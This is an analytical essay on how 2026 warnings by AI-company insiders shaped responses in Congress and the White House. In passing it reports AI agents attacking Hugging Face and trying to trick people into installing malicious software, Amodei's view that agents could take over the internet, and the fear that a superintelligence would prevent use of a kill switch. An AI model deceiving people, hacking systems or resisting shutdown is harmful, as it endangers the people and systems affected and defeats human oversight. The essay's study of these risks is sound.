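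The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collects objections to the statement. Some critics asked why the signatories did not stop the work themselves. Others suspected large companies of trying to keep out competitors, or doubted that China would wait while American laboratories slowed. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was decent by 2024 standards but far from candid.

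The first objection overlooks why the signatories wanted coordination. An employee who stops work alone does not slow the industry, and a company that stops alone loses its lead. The newsletter's own complaint is harder to answer. It argued that outsiders would hear "competitive pressure" as a refusal to stop making money while others were still making it, and that people this senior could have proposed a date or a first draft of criteria. In Kingdon's terms, the signatories described a problem and asked someone else to develop the policy.

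### Coxon's post and the replies

Six weeks later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (Kanchwala, 2026), and he called for more coordination across the industry, arguing that companies should not settle questions of safety among themselves. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes him saying the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Hopkins reports that the post had 104 million views, though a view on X may mean only that someone scrolled past.

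In the sentence that spread furthest, Coxon wrote that AI's own builders sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Some of Coxon's former colleagues, who were well placed to know, confirmed this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years".

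These replies are strong evidence of sincerity but add little evidence about the danger, because Hubinger and Marks gave their opinions without publishing new test results. Sincerity may still have been the more pressing question for legislators, many of whom had heard that such warnings were a sales pitch. It is hard to see what a company gains when its own head of alignment science says it has no plan.

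### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a long essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on his personal website. He wrote that two things had convinced him that companies must slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He thought that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than the ones in that attack, might be able to take over the whole internet in six to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

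His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company admits embedded evaluators from outside. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

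Amodei also explains why he wants to slow down now, though he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could do little to deceive people or carry out attacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He believes one or two extra years of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

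A warning of extinction calls for government action only if policy can change the odds. Amodei gives a reason to think it can, which Coxon's post lacked. But the estimate of one or two years is a judgement, and he does not show in his case for pacing that alignment research would progress faster than the abilities it has to control.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, as Karpf notes. Cheng's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026) calls it a rare moment of agreement among competitors. Their support was valuable because a slowdown needs rivals to take part. But the plan's second step depends on help from the government. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A chief executive could therefore endorse the plan without changing anything until the government acted.

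### What members of Congress said

Members of Congress first reacted to Coxon and his colleagues, before Amodei's essay appeared. By 11 September, dozens of members, mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said that Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously" (BNN Bloomberg, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026).

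Most of their proposals were not new. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had already introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into every AI system. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar said they would soon introduce their ban on superintelligence. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills already before Congress, some meant to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. This fits Kingdon's account, in which proposals usually exist first and their supporters wait for a problem to attach them to.

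A proposal may only partly address the problem it is meant to solve. A kill switch would help against agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, if someone noticed the attack in time. It would do less to answer Coxon's warning, because the main fear about superintelligence is that it would stop people from using the switch.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, which Lieu had also suggested privately to House Democratic leaders. Some members disliked the idea because it might take subjects away from existing committees, but Solender's sources thought it had a decent chance. One supporter, a senior Democrat on another committee, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The member still wanted a select committee because it could learn about AI so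 that other committees' staff would not have to.

That is an example of the backfire that critics of extreme warnings predict, though it comes from one anonymous legislator. It also shows why counting supporters is a poor way to measure how many people a warning has persuaded. The opposite error is possible too, because members who found Coxon's claim absurd had little reason to say so in public. The dozens of members who spoke up therefore don't show how opinion was divided among the well over 400 others.

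Moran responded differently, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking. He had already co-sponsored the kill-switch bill, so a legislator can evidently support a safeguard and still dislike the alarm that draws public attention to it.

### Three weeks in the Senate, and four days in the House

House leaders did much less. The House had only four more days in session before the November election. Its Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres, and he gave no sign of wanting broader rules for AI. Many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027 if they won a majority.

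The Senate came closer to acting. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said he was drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar (The Korea Daily, 2026, *AI extinction risk*). Bills with the majority leader's support are usually much more likely to pass. On 10 September, Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. On 15 September, two more senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

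The day after Hawley and Blumenthal's appeal, Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*) judged that the chance to act before the election had essentially gone. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would introduce a joint bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the policies were ready, but the politics was not. One political obstacle was President Trump's opposition to regulation (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*).

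### The White House

Trump said on 10 September that he did not share Coxon's concerns about AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the warnings as fear of data centres and of change, expressed in well-crafted tweets. He thought competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could deal with the risks. His dismissal of the warnings is no more disinterested than a company's warning, because he had his own quarrel with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and Michael said that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had already moved to other suppliers.

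On 29 September, Trump brought the heads of the leading companies to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

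The signatories and the administration disagreed about what the accord meant. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. If officials share that view, the accord could help close the policy window in one of the ways Kingdon described, by making people feel they have dealt with the problem. But the accord cannot have caused the Senate talks to stall, because news of the stall came out early that morning, hours before the signing.

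The same day, Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents, and he asked Congress to write the term into law (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order could make the warnings harder to express. If officials use "Super Intelligence" for a program that answers questions about tax forms, they would lack a separate term for AI far beyond human ability, and a proposal to ban superintelligence would sound like a proposal to ban every chatbot. There is no evidence that Trump intended this effect, and he seems to like the term because it sounds impressive.

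International coordination fared worst. The July signatories had asked for an international effort, and Amodei's third step also called for one. During the Chinese president's state visit in September, the White House moved towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, which Amodei later applauded. But by early October, Trump was rejecting calls for such cooperation (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

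### Where the proposals stood in early December

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November election, starting in January. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes bills, on subjects from copyright to kill switches, that were still in committee. The table shows what had happened to the main proposals on frontier AI.

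| Proposal | In September | In early December |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switches (Lieu and Moran) | Already introduced | In committee |
| Select committee on AI | House Democratic leader undecided | A matter for the new Congress |
| Joint Senate safety bill | Expected within days, then stalled | Not enacted |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Sponsors asked for a vote | Not enacted |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | In committee |
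| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July | Revised and strengthened |
| MONITOR Act | Not yet introduced | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Not yet published | Discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican |

The last three bills have the same basic design. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up tests for advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. Under Schiff's bill, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills the strongest and most comprehensive to date. It also notes that none of the three would override stronger state laws, which it calls "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The FRONTIER Act is an example, since its July version would have overridden state laws on frontier AI.

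So the warnings may have changed the content of proposals as well as their number. But a bill introduced in December 2026 expires when the new Congress convenes in January and must then be reintroduced. Members use bills at this stage mainly to announce what they intend to do next, and they can be ambitious because nobody will vote on the text. To become law in the new Congress, a bill will also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

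Attention in Congress had clearly grown. In January, a rough analysis of members' public statements had found only about 20 who took human-level AI seriously. In September, dozens called for urgent action. The two measures are not the same, but they suggest a real increase. The attention also lasted beyond the first week, and in early December members sharply questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang in a series of hearings.

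The absence of a federal law after three months is weak evidence about whether the warnings will eventually lead to one. Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, even though the spill was plainly visible. If the new Congress passes nothing by early 2028, the same comparison will be evidence that the warnings won't lead to a law.

The executive branch moved faster than Congress. By December, the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing system would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. If they are right, an administration that publicly favours self-policing was in practice deciding which models companies could release.

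Amodei was still asking for legislation in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the accord with advocating steps similar to his first one and says that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He then proposes five elements for a law:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors
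- pacing of the frontier as a whole

The first three had at least some support in the accord or in the bills before Congress. The last two would slow development, and he was still trying to persuade people to support them. The warnings seem to have done more to build agreement on inspecting AI companies than on restraining them.

### Incidents, elections and earlier campaigns

The most serious rival explanation is that agents hacking into real systems alarmed Washington, and that the warnings merely came at the same time. On 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on the laboratories to negotiate a joint "pacing framework" that outsiders could verify. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) cited agents' recent behaviour as the reason, including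 attempts to trick people into installing malicious software, and called it "a warning shot". Hawley, too, had asked for details of the Hugging Face attack.

The incidents also affected the warnings. The AI Daily Brief thought the attack was almost certainly the main catalyst for the July statement, and Amodei gives it as one of his two reasons. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". Without the incidents, there might have been no essay and no accord.

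The incidents do not explain the timing of the rush in Congress. Members had known about the Hugging Face attack since July, yet dozens spoke out in the three days after Coxon's post. A plausible account is that the post triggered the response and the incidents made the post believable. But Congress was in recess in August, so members who were already worried may have waited until September to say so. Counting members' daily statements about AI from July onwards would help test this account. If the count was already climbing steeply in the first week of September, the post explains less of the response.

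Some of the policy changes also began too early for the September warnings to have caused them. In June, Trump signed an executive order that set a 1 August deadline for a safety-testing framework, so his administration was moving towards testing before any of the insiders spoke. California enacted rules for independent AI auditors in the same week as Coxon's post, but the state's legislative session ends in August, so legislators must have voted on the rules before he posted.

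The election is another possible cause. Coxon posted eight weeks before voters chose a new Congress, and Democrats, who were in the minority, had reason to attack Republicans for inaction. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said "Republicans should be ashamed" of having done nothing for four years. This helps explain why most of those who called for action were Democrats and why so many of them talked about 2027. Newsweek quotes Sanders as saying that AI became "a major campaign issue all over the country". But members introduced stronger bills after the election on 3 November, when interest should have dropped if electioneering had been the main cause. The election also made it harder to pass a law in September, because members went home to campaign.

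Years of campaigning probably affected what members of Congress proposed more than when they spoke. Amodei had testified to the Senate about AI risks in July 2023. ControlAI had spent months briefing congressional offices, and California, New York and Illinois had already passed safety laws that federal legislators could copy. Like Birkland's earthquake engineers, these groups had proposals ready when the issue gained attention. Their work alone had not caused comparable alarm in Congress, which suggests that it contributed to the September response but was not enough to cause it.

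The warning itself may have drawn Washington's response because Coxon was an insider who knew what his colleagues believed, and because he gave up his equity to speak. His sacrifice should not be exaggerated, since he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs. Personal sacrifice also can't have been enough to produce the response, because Daniel Kokotajlo risked a large sum when he left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar message, and Congress did not respond on anything like this scale.

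Several things had changed between Kokotajlo's resignation and Coxon's. AI agents had broken into real companies, more than a thousand employees had asked for a way to slow down, and Coxon's colleagues backed him publicly within a day. Coxon was also unusually blunt, saying that AI could kill everyone and giving a date. The July statement had far more signatories, and more senior ones, but it mentioned no deaths and asked for "tools". That contrast favours Soares's advice to speak plainly, but with only two cases, and a recess between them, it is impossible to separate the effect of the wording from that of the timing.
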